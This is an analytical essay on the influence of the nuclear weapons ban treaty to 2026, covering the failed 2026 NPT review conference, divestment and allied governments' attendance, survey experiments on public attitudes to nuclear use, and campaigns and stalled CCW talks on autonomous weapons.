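Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi said at the meeting that nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed". Inter Press Service's *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (2026) points out that he had used similar words in 2017. China's arsenal has more than doubled since then.

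### The NPT conference of May 2026

The NPT's four-week review conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The dispute had nothing to do with the TPNW, although critics had long warned that the ban would damage the NPT.

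Humanitarian language had spread far enough to remain in the failed draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the fourth revision still mentioned the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear war, the communities affected, the clean-up of contaminated land, and the TPNW itself. The humanitarian passages were weaker or shorter than in the first draft. Negotiators had also removed references to the urgency of disarmament and to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, criticism of growing arsenals, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and concern about stationing them in allied countries.

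Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on the number and role of their weapons. The American delegate said afterwards that the United States had been prepared to accept the fourth revision, which mentioned the ban treaty, even though Washington had told its allies in 2016 to vote against negotiating one. The humanitarian wording probably survived because it required nothing of the nuclear-weapon states.

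### What the treaty could have influenced

The TPNW does not deserve blame for the growth in arsenals. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's rivalry with the United States and doubts about American protection would have pushed governments towards nuclear weapons with or without a ban. The treaty also deserves no credit for the fall in the total number of warheads, which results from decisions Moscow and Washington made long before it existed.

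Public pressure is unlikely to have had much effect in Russia or China. Williams counts 86 ICAN partner organisations in the United States, 57 in France and 31 in Britain, but only two in China and one in Russia. The treaty's influence should therefore appear first in democracies, where campaigners can reach voters, legislators and investors, and at the UN, where non-nuclear states have most of the votes.

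Critics feared that a ban would weaken the democracies while Russia and China kept their weapons. So far, Britain and France have not acted on public pressure, and they have strengthened their forces in response to Russia. This removes one objection to the treaty, but only because the campaign has failed to persuade the two governments.

Sanders-Zakre and Fihn estimated in 2021 that organisations in non-member states would begin following the norm within a few years, and that those states' governments, including nuclear-armed ones, would bring their weapons policies closer to the treaty within a decade.

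### Pension funds and banks

Investors are the best example of the hoped-for early change. A fund that excludes nuclear weapons sells its shares and bonds in the companies that make warheads, missiles or their main parts, and buys no more. ABP, the largest pension fund in the Netherlands, announced such a policy in January 2018, four months after the TPNW opened for signature, and gave itself a year to sell. Williams dates the sale to 2019. The policy also covered tobacco, and the fund held about €3.3 billion in the two industries together, less than one per cent of its assets.

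ABP gave reasons close to the humanitarian argument. It would exclude a product if it harmed people by its nature, shareholders could not change that, the world would lose nothing without it, and a global treaty aimed to eliminate it. The TPNW helped nuclear weapons meet the last condition, though ABP could also have cited the NPT. The third condition is more surprising, because a supporter of deterrence would say that without nuclear weapons the world would lose its protection against war.

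Investors did not need the treaty to exclude nuclear weapons contractors, as Norway's state oil fund shows. Its 2004 ethical guidelines ruled out companies that make weapons whose normal use violates basic humanitarian principles. By 2006, a year before ICAN's launch and more than a decade before the treaty, the fund had excluded Boeing and other nuclear contractors.

The sums that stayed invested are far larger. Williams cites ICAN's estimate that banks, pension funds and other investors put $748 billion into nuclear weapons between 2017 and 2019. That figure counts investment in whole companies, some of which also make airliners or radar. In a 2025 survey, ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX found 260 financial institutions with substantial links to the producers, down from 287 the year before, but the value of the shares and bonds they held had risen to about $514 billion.

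Divestment was never likely to cut off funding for nuclear weapons, because a company that builds submarines or missiles for its own government has a buyer that will pay what the programme costs. Exclusion by investors can still embarrass a company and stigmatise the weapons as tobacco has been stigmatised, but even that effect is reversible. Since 2022 European governments have urged investors to support rearmament, and in 2025 Allianz Global Investors, a large German fund manager, relaxed its rules to let many of its funds invest in nuclear weapons work that the NPT permits.

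### Cities and parliaments

ICAN also asks cities to endorse the treaty and legislators to pledge to work for it. Hundreds of cities have endorsed it, including Berlin, Rome, Washington and New York, and Williams reports pledges from legislators in the United States, France and Britain. These appeals give people in nuclear-armed and allied states a way to publicly disagree with their governments.

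Mayors have no say over warheads, however, so signing carries little risk for them, and none of these national governments has moved closer to the treaty as a result. Cities have more influence over money. In December 2021 New York's city council called on the official who oversees the city's pension funds to divest them from nuclear weapon makers. A legislator's pledge could matter more, but only if enough colleagues share it to form a government. Switzerland's parliament went further and instructed its government to join the treaty, but the government refused, citing the worsening security situation and a preference for working through the NPT.

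### Allied governments that came and then stayed away

A government can send diplomats to observe and speak at a TPNW meeting without taking on any obligations or changing its alliance or policy. Germany and Norway, both NATO members, decided to observe after new coalitions took office in 2021, and Belgium and the Netherlands also sent delegates to the first meeting in 2022. Pressure from domestic parties and campaigners had some effect on these decisions, since the United States would have preferred these governments to stay away.

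Belgium, Germany and Norway returned in 2023 but did not attend the March 2025 meeting. According to a report in the Hiroshima newspaper Chugoku Shimbun, cited by Kuramitsu, a NATO diplomat said the members had consulted one another and decided not to attend. Albania was the only NATO member to attend, and it left after the first day. That week, Macron said France was open to discussing how its nuclear weapons might protect other European countries. By 2026, Germany was in talks with France about this.

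These governments could have changed course without rejecting the humanitarian evidence, because they had become more afraid of Russia and less certain of American help. Sweden had already weighed the same choice in 2019, when an inquiry concluded that joining the TPNW in its existing form would "without any doubt" prevent the country from entering NATO. ICAN complained that the inquiry had misrepresented the treaty, but Sweden followed the inquiry's advice and joined NATO in 2024.

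Japan has never observed a treaty meeting, even after Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. Jiji Press' *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said on 24 November 2026 that the treaty was inconsistent with Japan's deterrence policy and that attending "would send the wrong message". Hiroshima's mayor, Kazumi Matsui, said this went against the wishes of the hibakusha. Inter Press Service reports that Japan's government is considering an emergency exception to its long-standing rule against bringing nuclear weapons into the country.

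Motegi's reason for Japan's absence implies that the treaty has some symbolic force, because staying away would hardly matter if nobody cared what attendance meant. But Japan used its absence to reassure the United States and warn its neighbours. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan among those outside the treaty. None of the European countries that host American nuclear bombs has asked for their removal since 2017.

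### The G20 and nuclear threats

In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, declared in Bali that the "use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible." ICAN sees the treaty's influence in this sentence. Five months earlier, the TPNW's members had condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". Indonesia, which hosted the summit, and Brazil had signed the treaty, and Mexico and South Africa were already members.

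So the treaty's supporters were present and had suitable wording ready. But Russia had been hinting at nuclear use for months, which gave most of the others a reason to object regardless of the treaty. Xi had publicly opposed nuclear threats earlier that month, when the German chancellor visited Beijing. The TPNW may have shaped the phrase, but its members could not have got China or the United States to accept it if those governments had not wanted to restrain Russia.

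The six nuclear-armed states do not read the sentence in the Bali declaration as condemning deterrence itself, although that is its literal meaning. They distinguish between threatening a neighbour and maintaining a general readiness to retaliate, a distinction TPNW members reject. Two years after Bali, Russia widened the circumstances in which it says it might use nuclear weapons.

### Votes on studying nuclear war

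The treaty's members have had more success getting international bodies to study the effects of nuclear war. Their scientific advisers proposed the panel that is now preparing a UN report for 2027. In November 2024, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the panel by 144 votes to three, with 30 abstentions. China voted in favour, Britain, France and Russia voted against, and the United States abstained. The British government said the devastating consequences of nuclear war were already well established.

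American officials had said much the same about the Oslo conference. It is a weak reason to oppose this panel, because scientists still disagree about how many people would go hungry. The three governments may have been more worried about how campaigners would use the findings. But if the panel reports wide uncertainty, its work could also help defenders of deterrence.

The World Health Organization (WHO) studied the health effects of nuclear war in the 1980s and last updated its work in 1993. Its mandate for this work later lapsed. In May 2025 its member states voted 86 to 14, with 28 abstentions, to have it resume the work. The sponsors included Pacific states damaged by nuclear tests, and the opposition came mostly from nuclear-armed states and their allies.

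In these two cases the link to the humanitarian initiative is fairly direct, because the same governments and doctors' groups promoted the studies, which covered the same questions as the conferences of 2013 and 2014. Neither study can make anyone disarm, but the votes forced some nuclear-armed states to oppose research in public, which is awkward for governments that say they understand the consequences.

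### Can the treaty bind states that reject it?

The TPNW binds only its members. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies the same rule to every treaty, and the rule protects small countries as well as large ones.

A similar rule can still bind states outside the treaty if it becomes part of customary law, which is unwritten. This happens when states generally follow the rule and do so because they believe the law requires it. For example, if nearly every coastal state lets foreign ships pass peacefully and considers itself obliged to, a coastal state that has signed no treaty on the subject must let them pass too. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the International Court of Justice added that the states following the rule must include those whose interests it particularly affects.

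A customary rule against possessing nuclear weapons would require both general practice and a sense of legal obligation, and both are missing. The possessors keep their weapons, some 30 allies rely on them, and none of these states thinks it is breaking the law. Williams cites Mallory Stewart and Newell Highsmith, who argued in 2018 that the rule would exist only if all states chose not to possess the weapons and did so out of legal obligation. That test is too strict, because custom does not require unanimity. Supporters could also say that the Marshall Islands and Kazakhstan are specially affected, given what nuclear tests did to their people. Still, the practice is not general when the countries with the largest armed forces do the opposite.

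Under a widely accepted doctrine, a state that objects clearly and consistently while a rule of customary international law is forming is not bound by that rule. In October 2018 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that the TPNW would not bind them and that they rejected any claim that it contributed to customary law. NATO also rejected that claim in December 2020. These statements protect the governments that made them if a customary rule emerges, and they are also evidence that no such rule has emerged.

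The treaty's supporters hope its prohibition will bind even states that persistently object to it. In 2022 they told the NPT review conference that they were building a "robust global peremptory norm" against nuclear weapons. Peremptory norms, such as the bans on slavery and genocide, allow no exceptions, so they bind persistent objectors too. But a norm becomes peremptory only when a very large and representative majority of states accepts that it allows no exceptions, and the TPNW's 75 members are well short of that.

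A rule against using nuclear weapons is more likely to become law than one against owning them. No state has used them in war since 1945, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice saw the beginnings of a shared belief that use was illegal, but thought that "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" prevented that belief from becoming law. Supporters could return to the court and argue that the treaty and the G20's statement have changed the balance between that belief and deterrence. Williams warns that they might lose, and that a defeat would damage the treaty. The risk is considerable, since adherence to deterrence is at least as strong now as it was in 1996.

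### Two verdicts on the treaty

Williams concludes that supporters have carried out their method fairly well without achieving disarmament. They reframed the debate, wrote a ban and strengthened the norm among themselves, but she sees little sign that it is spreading to the states that matter most. She credits the humanitarian conferences with educating a new generation of nuclear experts, including herself, and the campaign with reviving public interest in northern Europe.

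Williams also criticises supporters for treating all possessors alike, as if Russia's nuclear threats and China's expansion were equivalent to the United States replacing old weapons while keeping its total steady. She wants them to work with the more transparent nuclear-weapon states to reduce risks, and to hold the others to account. This distinction is becoming harder to maintain, because SIPRI expects American deployments to rise too, and Britain and France have become more secretive. Williams would not welcome the campaign's success in the West either, because she believes that NATO members joining the treaty would weaken deterrence and embolden Moscow and Beijing. By her standard, the treaty can hardly succeed unless the authoritarian states also move towards disarmament.

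Supporters measure success differently. Ritchie and Egeland describe the treaty as part of a collective resistance to the practices that make nuclear weapons seem legitimate, which they expect to take a long time. Egeland thinks that pressure on democracies might make them more willing to negotiate with other nuclear-armed states, even if they never join the treaty. Kmentt argues that the treaty can affect nuclear policy without binding the possessors, and that it makes them accountable for the danger their weapons pose to everyone else. Williams accepts Kmentt's point that states relying on deterrence have no monopoly on defining security. In 2024, the political scientist Charli Carpenter made the stronger claim that the reframing had weakened the weapons' "symbolic power" and reduced them to "a stigmatized means of warfare", in a passage quoted in UMass Amherst's *Charli Carpenter Writes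 About the Movement Against Nuclear Weapons* (2024).

Governments now have to explain themselves more often. Motegi had to justify missing a meeting, and in 2022 Presidents Biden and Macron said jointly that the treaty did not reflect the security environment. In norm theory, such explanations are a sign that a norm exists. But a stigmatised government would be expected to apologise or play down its weapons, whereas Macron announced an increase. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says some world leaders now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. The TPNW's members expressed alarm in December 2026 at the growing reliance on deterrence, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*.

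Stigma can take decades to work, as it did against slavery, so eight years of disappointing results do not refute the theory. But no result could refute it if there were no time limit, so the timetable from 2021 is useful. Some pension funds and many cities have partly fulfilled its first prediction. The second is that nuclear-armed states and other states outside the treaty will have moved their weapons policies closer to it by around 2031, when the NPT's members next hold a review conference. Halfway through that period, most of those policies have moved further from the treaty.

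## 2013 to 2026: surveys and experiments on whether humanitarian messages change minds

On 11 October 2024 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Nihon Hidankyo, the confederation of hibakusha groups. RTÉ (2024) reported that the committee's chair, Jørgen Watne Frydnes, praised the survivors' contribution to "the establishment of the nuclear taboo" and said the taboo was now under pressure. According to DW's *Nihon Hidankyo* (2024), the committee called their testimony a "unique" contribution to widespread opposition to nuclear weapons. Terumi Tanaka, the group's co-chair, opposed possession as well as use, saying in his Nobel lecture that "we must not allow the possession of a single nuclear weapon" (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, *Japan's Hibakusha Group "Nihon Hidankyo" Awarded Nobel Peace Prize*, 2024).

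Someone can oppose using nuclear weapons but want their country to own them, or want to get rid of them but distrust the TPNW. Since 2013, political scientists have studied attitudes toward using nuclear weapons, owning them, and the treaty, mostly with survey experiments. They randomly assign people to read different versions of a text and compare the groups' answers, so any difference beyond chance must come from the text.

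### Taboo or calculation

Tannenwald, who made the best-known case for a nuclear taboo, describes it as a widespread revulsion toward all nuclear weapons, including small ones. Someone who holds this taboo rejects a nuclear strike without asking what it would achieve. She found that American leaders felt the public's opposition when they considered using the bomb in Korea and Vietnam. She told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint is "the fact that we think of them as different from conventional weapons".

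Other scholars explain the same restraint by self-interest. The enemy or its ally might retaliate, and conventional bombs can often achieve the same military aim. A government may also worry about its reputation or about setting a precedent for others. The political scientist T. V. Paul therefore prefers the term "tradition of non-use".

The two explanations predict different survey results. Support for a nuclear strike should rise with its military advantage if people are weighing consequences, but the advantage should make little difference if they hold a taboo.

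### How much a military advantage matters

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory, which the United States could attack with nuclear or conventional missiles. Either attack would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear attack. That share was 39 per cent when the conventional attack's chance of success was 70 per cent, and just over half when it was 45 per cent.

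Four in five people avoided the nuclear option when it offered no advantage, so some aversion exists. But about a third of the public would evidently abandon that aversion if the conventional attack became half as likely to work. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the aversion was weak and had few features of a taboo.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) gave participants a much harsher choice, modelled on the one the United States faced in 1945 (Stanford News, 2017). In an imaginary war with Iran, the president could either invade and lose 20,000 American soldiers or drop an atomic bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 60 per cent of participants approved of a nuclear attack that killed 100,000 civilians. Sagan told an audience at Harvard that almost as many approved when the number was two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Since Iran has no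 nuclear weapons, participants had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation, and most did not consider the civilian deaths alone a sufficient reason to object.

People may accept nuclear attacks by foreign governments as readily as attacks by their own. Schwartz (2024) ran experiments in the United States and India in which he varied the country that used the bomb, always against a target without nuclear weapons. He writes in Lawfare that support ranged from 37 to 54 per cent and was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack. In 1950, by contrast, American officials predicted in NSC 68, a secret strategy paper, that Western Europeans would doubt the justice of a nuclear war more than Americans would.

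Frydnes's warning about pressure on the taboo fits what governments say better than what the Russian public thinks. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes a 2025 study which found that Russian attitudes to nuclear strikes on NATO countries had stayed stable despite the invasion of Ukraine and the accompanying threats.

### Whether ordinary people are the right ones to ask

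These surveys do not refute Tannenwald's history, because she wrote about presidents and their advisers, who may have felt a taboo that most voters in 2015 did not share. In war games, officials have been strongly reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when a strike offered a large military advantage. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that officials and the public differ partly because most people know little about nuclear weapons and seldom think about them. Opinions that people form while answering a survey are easy to change.

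*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an essay in the journal *International Organization*, criticises the survey research on theoretical grounds. It argues that scholars need to separate the possible reasons for restraint, because each implies a different future. For example, several countries are investing in small, accurate nuclear weapons that might kill few civilians. That accuracy might make the weapons acceptable to people who object to the destruction of cities, but not to people who object to the weapons because they are nuclear.

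This is awkward for the humanitarian initiative, whose evidence was mostly about cities. Campaigners who describe Hiroshima have a strong case against large weapons, but they need Tannenwald's sharp distinction between nuclear and conventional arms to rule out small ones, such as the weapon used at sea in Britain's example.

### What happens when people read about the victims

Koch and Wells (2019), in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?*, came closest to testing the humanitarian argument. They suspected that people who approve of a nuclear strike do not picture its results. In their experiment, published in full in 2021, part of a representative sample of Americans read a vivid description of a nuclear explosion's aftermath. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*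 (2022) reports that these readers were less willing to support an attack, for both moral and self-interested reasons. An explicit risk of nuclear retaliation also lowered support.

Participants were more willing to back a strike if the president had decided on it than if they had to decide themselves. This suggests that the approval figures from the Iran experiment overstate how many Americans would choose to destroy a city.

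Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reused the Iran scenario and found that support for bombing the city fell when participants were reminded of the legal and moral rules against attacking civilians. A single sentence about the law can therefore affect opinion, which is encouraging for people who want to stigmatise weapons through a treaty. However, the experiment used old rules that the United States accepts, not the TPNW, which it rejects.

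Both experiments support the committee's view that knowledge of the victims can turn people against nuclear use. They are limited as evidence for a campaign because participants answered soon after reading and nobody argued the other side. Koch and Wells also used a description of the aftermath rather than the account of a survivor such as Setsuko Thurlow, which might move people more, or might move only those who already agree. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on a series of experiments, begun in 2019, that used the Iran scenario. It finds no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war. Answers varied with the context and with personal traits such as a wish to punish, so a message that works on one audience may fail with another.

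People can know that a weapon is terrible without feeling a strong aversion to it. *The lesser evil?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 2,350 people in the United States and Britain read about a nuclear, chemical or conventional attack in a war with North Korea. They recognised that the nuclear weapons were more destructive and less able to spare civilians, but objected more to the chemical ones. This supports Richard Price's doubt that the amount of harm decides which weapons people condemn.

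The result is somewhat encouraging for supporters of the TPNW, because chemical weapons have been stigmatized for about a century and almost every state has joined the treaty banning them. The law and the long-standing stigma may have changed attitudes in a way that facts about injuries could not. But the countries with the largest chemical arsenals joined that treaty, whereas no nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of a much older horror of poison.

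### Opposing use while wanting the bomb

The broadest evidence on possession comes from *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, by Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, which surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries in June 2023. Forty-five per cent strongly rejected the idea that using nuclear weapons could be moral, and another 20 per cent somewhat rejected it. Yet 53 per cent would approve if the United States answered a conventional attack on an ally with nuclear weapons. The 65 per cent who rejected the idea and the 53 per cent who would approve add up to 118 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of respondents must belong to both groups.

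In every country, most people also approved of American nuclear retaliation if an ally had suffered a nuclear attack. The Japanese result is surprising because in a 2018 experiment by Allison, Herzog and Ko, 85 per cent of Japanese participants would not support American nuclear use against North Korea even after a North Korean nuclear strike on Japan. The difference could be due to method, since the earlier study put people through a simulated crisis and the later one asked a general question, or to Russia's invasion of Ukraine between the two studies.

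Large majorities everywhere supported the TPNW, including about 75 per cent of people in allied states and 77 per cent in other countries without nuclear weapons. But many of the same people wanted their own country to have the bomb. Sukin and colleagues asked whether participants would approve if their government built nuclear weapons or, where it already had them, built more. In eight of the 24 countries most people said yes:

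| Country | Approve of building nuclear weapons, or more of them |
|---|---|
| Egypt | 85% |
| Saudi Arabia | 79% |
| India | 75% |
| South Korea | 69% |
| Turkey | 66% |
| Indonesia | 62% |
| Taiwan | 60% |
| Nigeria | 56% |

Indonesia and Nigeria belong to the TPNW, yet they are among the three countries where the fewest people strongly rejected nuclear use as immoral, at 26 and 27 per cent respectively. A government's membership is therefore poor evidence that its citizens consider the weapons shameful.

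Sukin and colleagues suggest that people may want disarmament for others and deterrence for themselves, or may prefer a world without nuclear weapons but want protection until it arrives. The wording of the treaty question probably also raised support for the treaty, since it described the TPNW as a United Nations treaty that "seeks to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide". Respondents who said yes may have imagined every country disarming, which is much easier to support than joining while Russia and China stay out.

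### How firmly people support the treaty

Baron, Gibbons and Herzog tested support for the treaty in the United States and Japan by exposing people to the arguments governments make against it. One group in each country simply read a description of the treaty. The others also read one of four messages:

- **Security.** The treaty would weaken the protection that nuclear weapons provide.
- **Institutions.** The treaty lacks effective verification and enforcement.
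- **Norms.** The treaty might damage the NPT.
- **Group pressure.** Most people like the participant oppose the treaty.

About 65 per cent of Americans supported the treaty before hearing any objection. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, by Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), found that the security and institutional arguments reduced support the most, and that either would bring it slightly below half. *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, by Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), reran the analysis, confirmed the main results and compared women with men. The table gives the change in support in percentage points.

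| Message | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| Institutions | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| Norms | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |
| Group pressure | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the overall effect of the norms message is borderline, and only the institutional argument clearly changed men's support. Women's support started much higher than men's, at 72 per cent against 58 per cent, and fell further. Complaints about weak verification reduced support at least as much as the defence of deterrence did. The negotiators who refused stricter inspections in 2017 may therefore have made it harder to win public support for the treaty in the United States.

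None of the messages did much to change participants' existing opposition to nuclear arms. Even the Americans who turned against the treaty opposed the weapons about as much as before.

Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition*, surveyed 1,333 people in Japan and got a very different result. Seventy-five per cent wanted Japan to join the treaty, 17.7 per cent were opposed and the rest were undecided. Support stayed between 72 and 75 per cent whichever message people read. With about 260 people in each group, the study could have missed a shift of five points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the biggest American effects.

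The survey ran from 9 to 12 August 2019, starting on the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, when Japanese people hear more about nuclear weapons than at almost any other time. That may have raised support somewhat. A poll by the broadcaster NHK the same year found 66 per cent in favour. But every group in the experiment answered on the same days, so the date does not explain why the objections failed. Japanese participants had probably heard the objections before, along with decades of survivors' testimony, while many Americans were hearing of both the treaty and the criticisms of it for the first time. This fits the committee's claim about the hibakusha, though the survey can't separate their influence from that of schools, museums and the bombings themselves.

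### Why governments can ignore the polls

Officials pay some attention to public opinion on nuclear use. In *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), Herzog and three colleagues asked government employees in the United States and Britain, and 103 British parliamentarians, to imagine advising their leader after Iran had killed thousands of soldiers in an attack that included nerve gas. Some participants read that 81 per cent of the public supported nuclear retaliation, and others that 81 per cent opposed it. Among the Americans, 57 per cent of those told that the public supported retaliation were likely to recommend a nuclear strike, compared with 34 per cent of those told that the public opposed it. The corresponding figures for the parliamentarians were 35 and 19 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance in so small a group.

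Public opinion had roughly half as much effect when the scenario was a North Korean nuclear attack, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. The polls were also fictional and far more lopsided than real ones usually are. Still, if testimony turned a public firmly against nuclear use, it might make a first strike less likely. Participants also took an Indian nuclear threat more seriously when they believed that Indians supported it, so public opposition could weaken a country's threats, which supporters of deterrence would consider a drawback.

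A popular majority may achieve much less when the issue is a treaty, as in Japan. In 2021, 71 per cent of the public but only 28 per cent of members of parliament wanted to join, according to APLN's *Grappling with the TPNW*. Baron and colleagues had earlier found 72 per cent in favour even among supporters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. Voters who want the treaty can still choose that party for its economic policy, so the government loses little support by refusing to join.

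Joining would more immediately strain Japan's relations with the United States. As *Mixed Message* explains, the United States has promised to defend Japan with its full range of capabilities, including nuclear ones. It pressed Japan to stay out of the negotiations and the treaty, and a former Japanese official complained of its "persistent interference". Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who represented a Hiroshima constituency, treated the TPNW as a final goal for once the world had found its way to disarmament. By 2026 threats from China, North Korea and Russia had put security at the top of the government's agenda, while American behaviour raised doubts about the promise to defend Japan, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Japan's Nuclear Arms Dilemma* (2026). Fear of losing American protection gives the government a reason to avoid offending the United States, regardless of public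 opinion.

Baron and colleagues expected in 2020 that Japanese leaders would not be able to avoid dealing with the treaty. They suggested that Japan send a delegation to the first meeting of the treaty's members as a modest concession to voters. Japan did not attend that meeting in 2022 and has not attended one since.

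## 2012 to 2026: the arguments used in campaigns to limit AI

Some campaigners against nuclear weapons turned to AI early on. In October 2012, the organisation Article 36, which had called for a nuclear ban that May, joined Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada and several other organisations in founding the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. It seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

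Campaigns about catastrophic AI risk began later and attracted different people, mostly computer scientists and technology executives. They have borrowed much less from the nuclear ban, and some of their members prefer arguments based on deterrence.

### What is wrong with an autonomous weapon

The campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all began with the injuries those weapons cause. Autonomous weapons fire ordinary bullets and explosives, so the wounds they cause are no worse than those from weapons that soldiers aim. Campaigners against autonomous weapons object instead to a machine making the decision to kill.

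Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argues that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines would dehumanise violence. It also argues that machines lack the judgement and compassion soldiers need to apply the laws of war, and that it might be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. The group wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that inherently lack "meaningful human control" or that target people, and regulates the rest.

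Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons also make a humanitarian argument. At talks in Geneva in July 2022, Russia, India and the United States said that these weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that a machine does not panic. Cuba's delegation replied that panic may be good in a human. Researchers could in principle test the claim about casualties, as they tested manufacturers' claims about cluster munitions, and the answer might change as the technology improves. The moral objection to these weapons would still apply if they proved more accurate than soldiers, but it is more abstract than a visible injury such as a child's missing leg.

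The campaign also has few victims to point to. Activists say that armies have sometimes used drones that strike independently, but not yet widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, makes the case for a treaty by citing recent drone attacks in Ukraine and Sudan, including a weekend of strikes that reportedly killed at least 19 people, ten of them children. But a drone with a human operator is not an autonomous weapon, and the treaty might not have prevented any of those deaths.

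### Lessons from the nuclear ban

The founders of Stop Killer Robots hoped to act before governments owned the weapons, whereas nuclear campaigners had to persuade governments to give up weapons they already had. After states adopted the TPNW in July 2017, Mines Action Canada drew up a list of lessons for Stop Killer Robots. The organization counted 71 years, 11 months and one day from the bombing of Hiroshima to the treaty, and concluded that prohibiting weapons is much easier before anyone uses them.

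The nuclear case is poor evidence that governments can ban a weapon before armies use it widely, because they did not try to negotiate a ban before August 1945, and their plans for international control failed soon afterwards. Blinding lasers are a better example, since governments banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. However, several major powers are determined to keep autonomous weapons, whereas none was determined to keep blinding lasers.

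Mines Action Canada also advised campaigners to talk about people's safety even when officials wanted to discuss "hard security", because this gives countries without powerful armies a reason to take part. It rejected the idea that supporters of deterrence are rational and everyone else is emotional, since both sides have values. It argued that governments should listen to the thousands of AI researchers who want a ban, as they should have listened to nuclear scientists in the 1940s, and that they should negotiate in meetings "open to all states and blockable by none".

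One of Mines Action Canada's lessons was that a treaty can affect states that reject it. It took the hostility of the United States, Britain and France towards the TPNW as a sign of this. Their hostility showed that they feared an effect, but most of their nuclear policies have since moved further from the treaty, so the lesson has held up poorly.

### Why the talks stalled in Geneva

Governments discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate agreements on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members took up autonomous weapons in 2014. They decide by consensus, so any member could block a decision.

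At a review conference in December 2021, most members wanted a binding treaty, but Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States were among those opposed. The members instead told a group of experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The following March, Russia refused to adopt the experts' agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva after the invasion of Ukraine. The group spent two of its five days on procedure and the other three in closed, informal sessions.

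In 2022 Human Rights Watch urged governments to leave this forum and negotiate elsewhere, as they had for landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. It credited those treaties to a shared aim, majority voting, firm deadlines, and the participation of campaigners and survivors. To vote in the final landmine talks in 1997, for example, governments first had to sign a declaration committing them to conclude a ban by the end of the year. Those that refused could only observe. The rules allowed two-thirds of the participants to outvote the rest, but they never had to, because opponents of a ban had already excluded themselves.

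This method produces a treaty quickly by leaving out the governments that most need to change. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that China, Russia and the United States have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. All three could also ignore a treaty on autonomous weapons. Still, such a treaty might achieve more without them than the TPNW has. Most of the TPNW's members would never have built a nuclear bomb, but dozens of countries could build or buy autonomous drones, so by joining they would give up weapons they might otherwise have had.

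Checking that they had done so would be difficult. Inspectors can look for a nuclear warhead, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval before it fires may depend on a software setting that its owner can change in minutes.

### The Vienna conference and the UN votes

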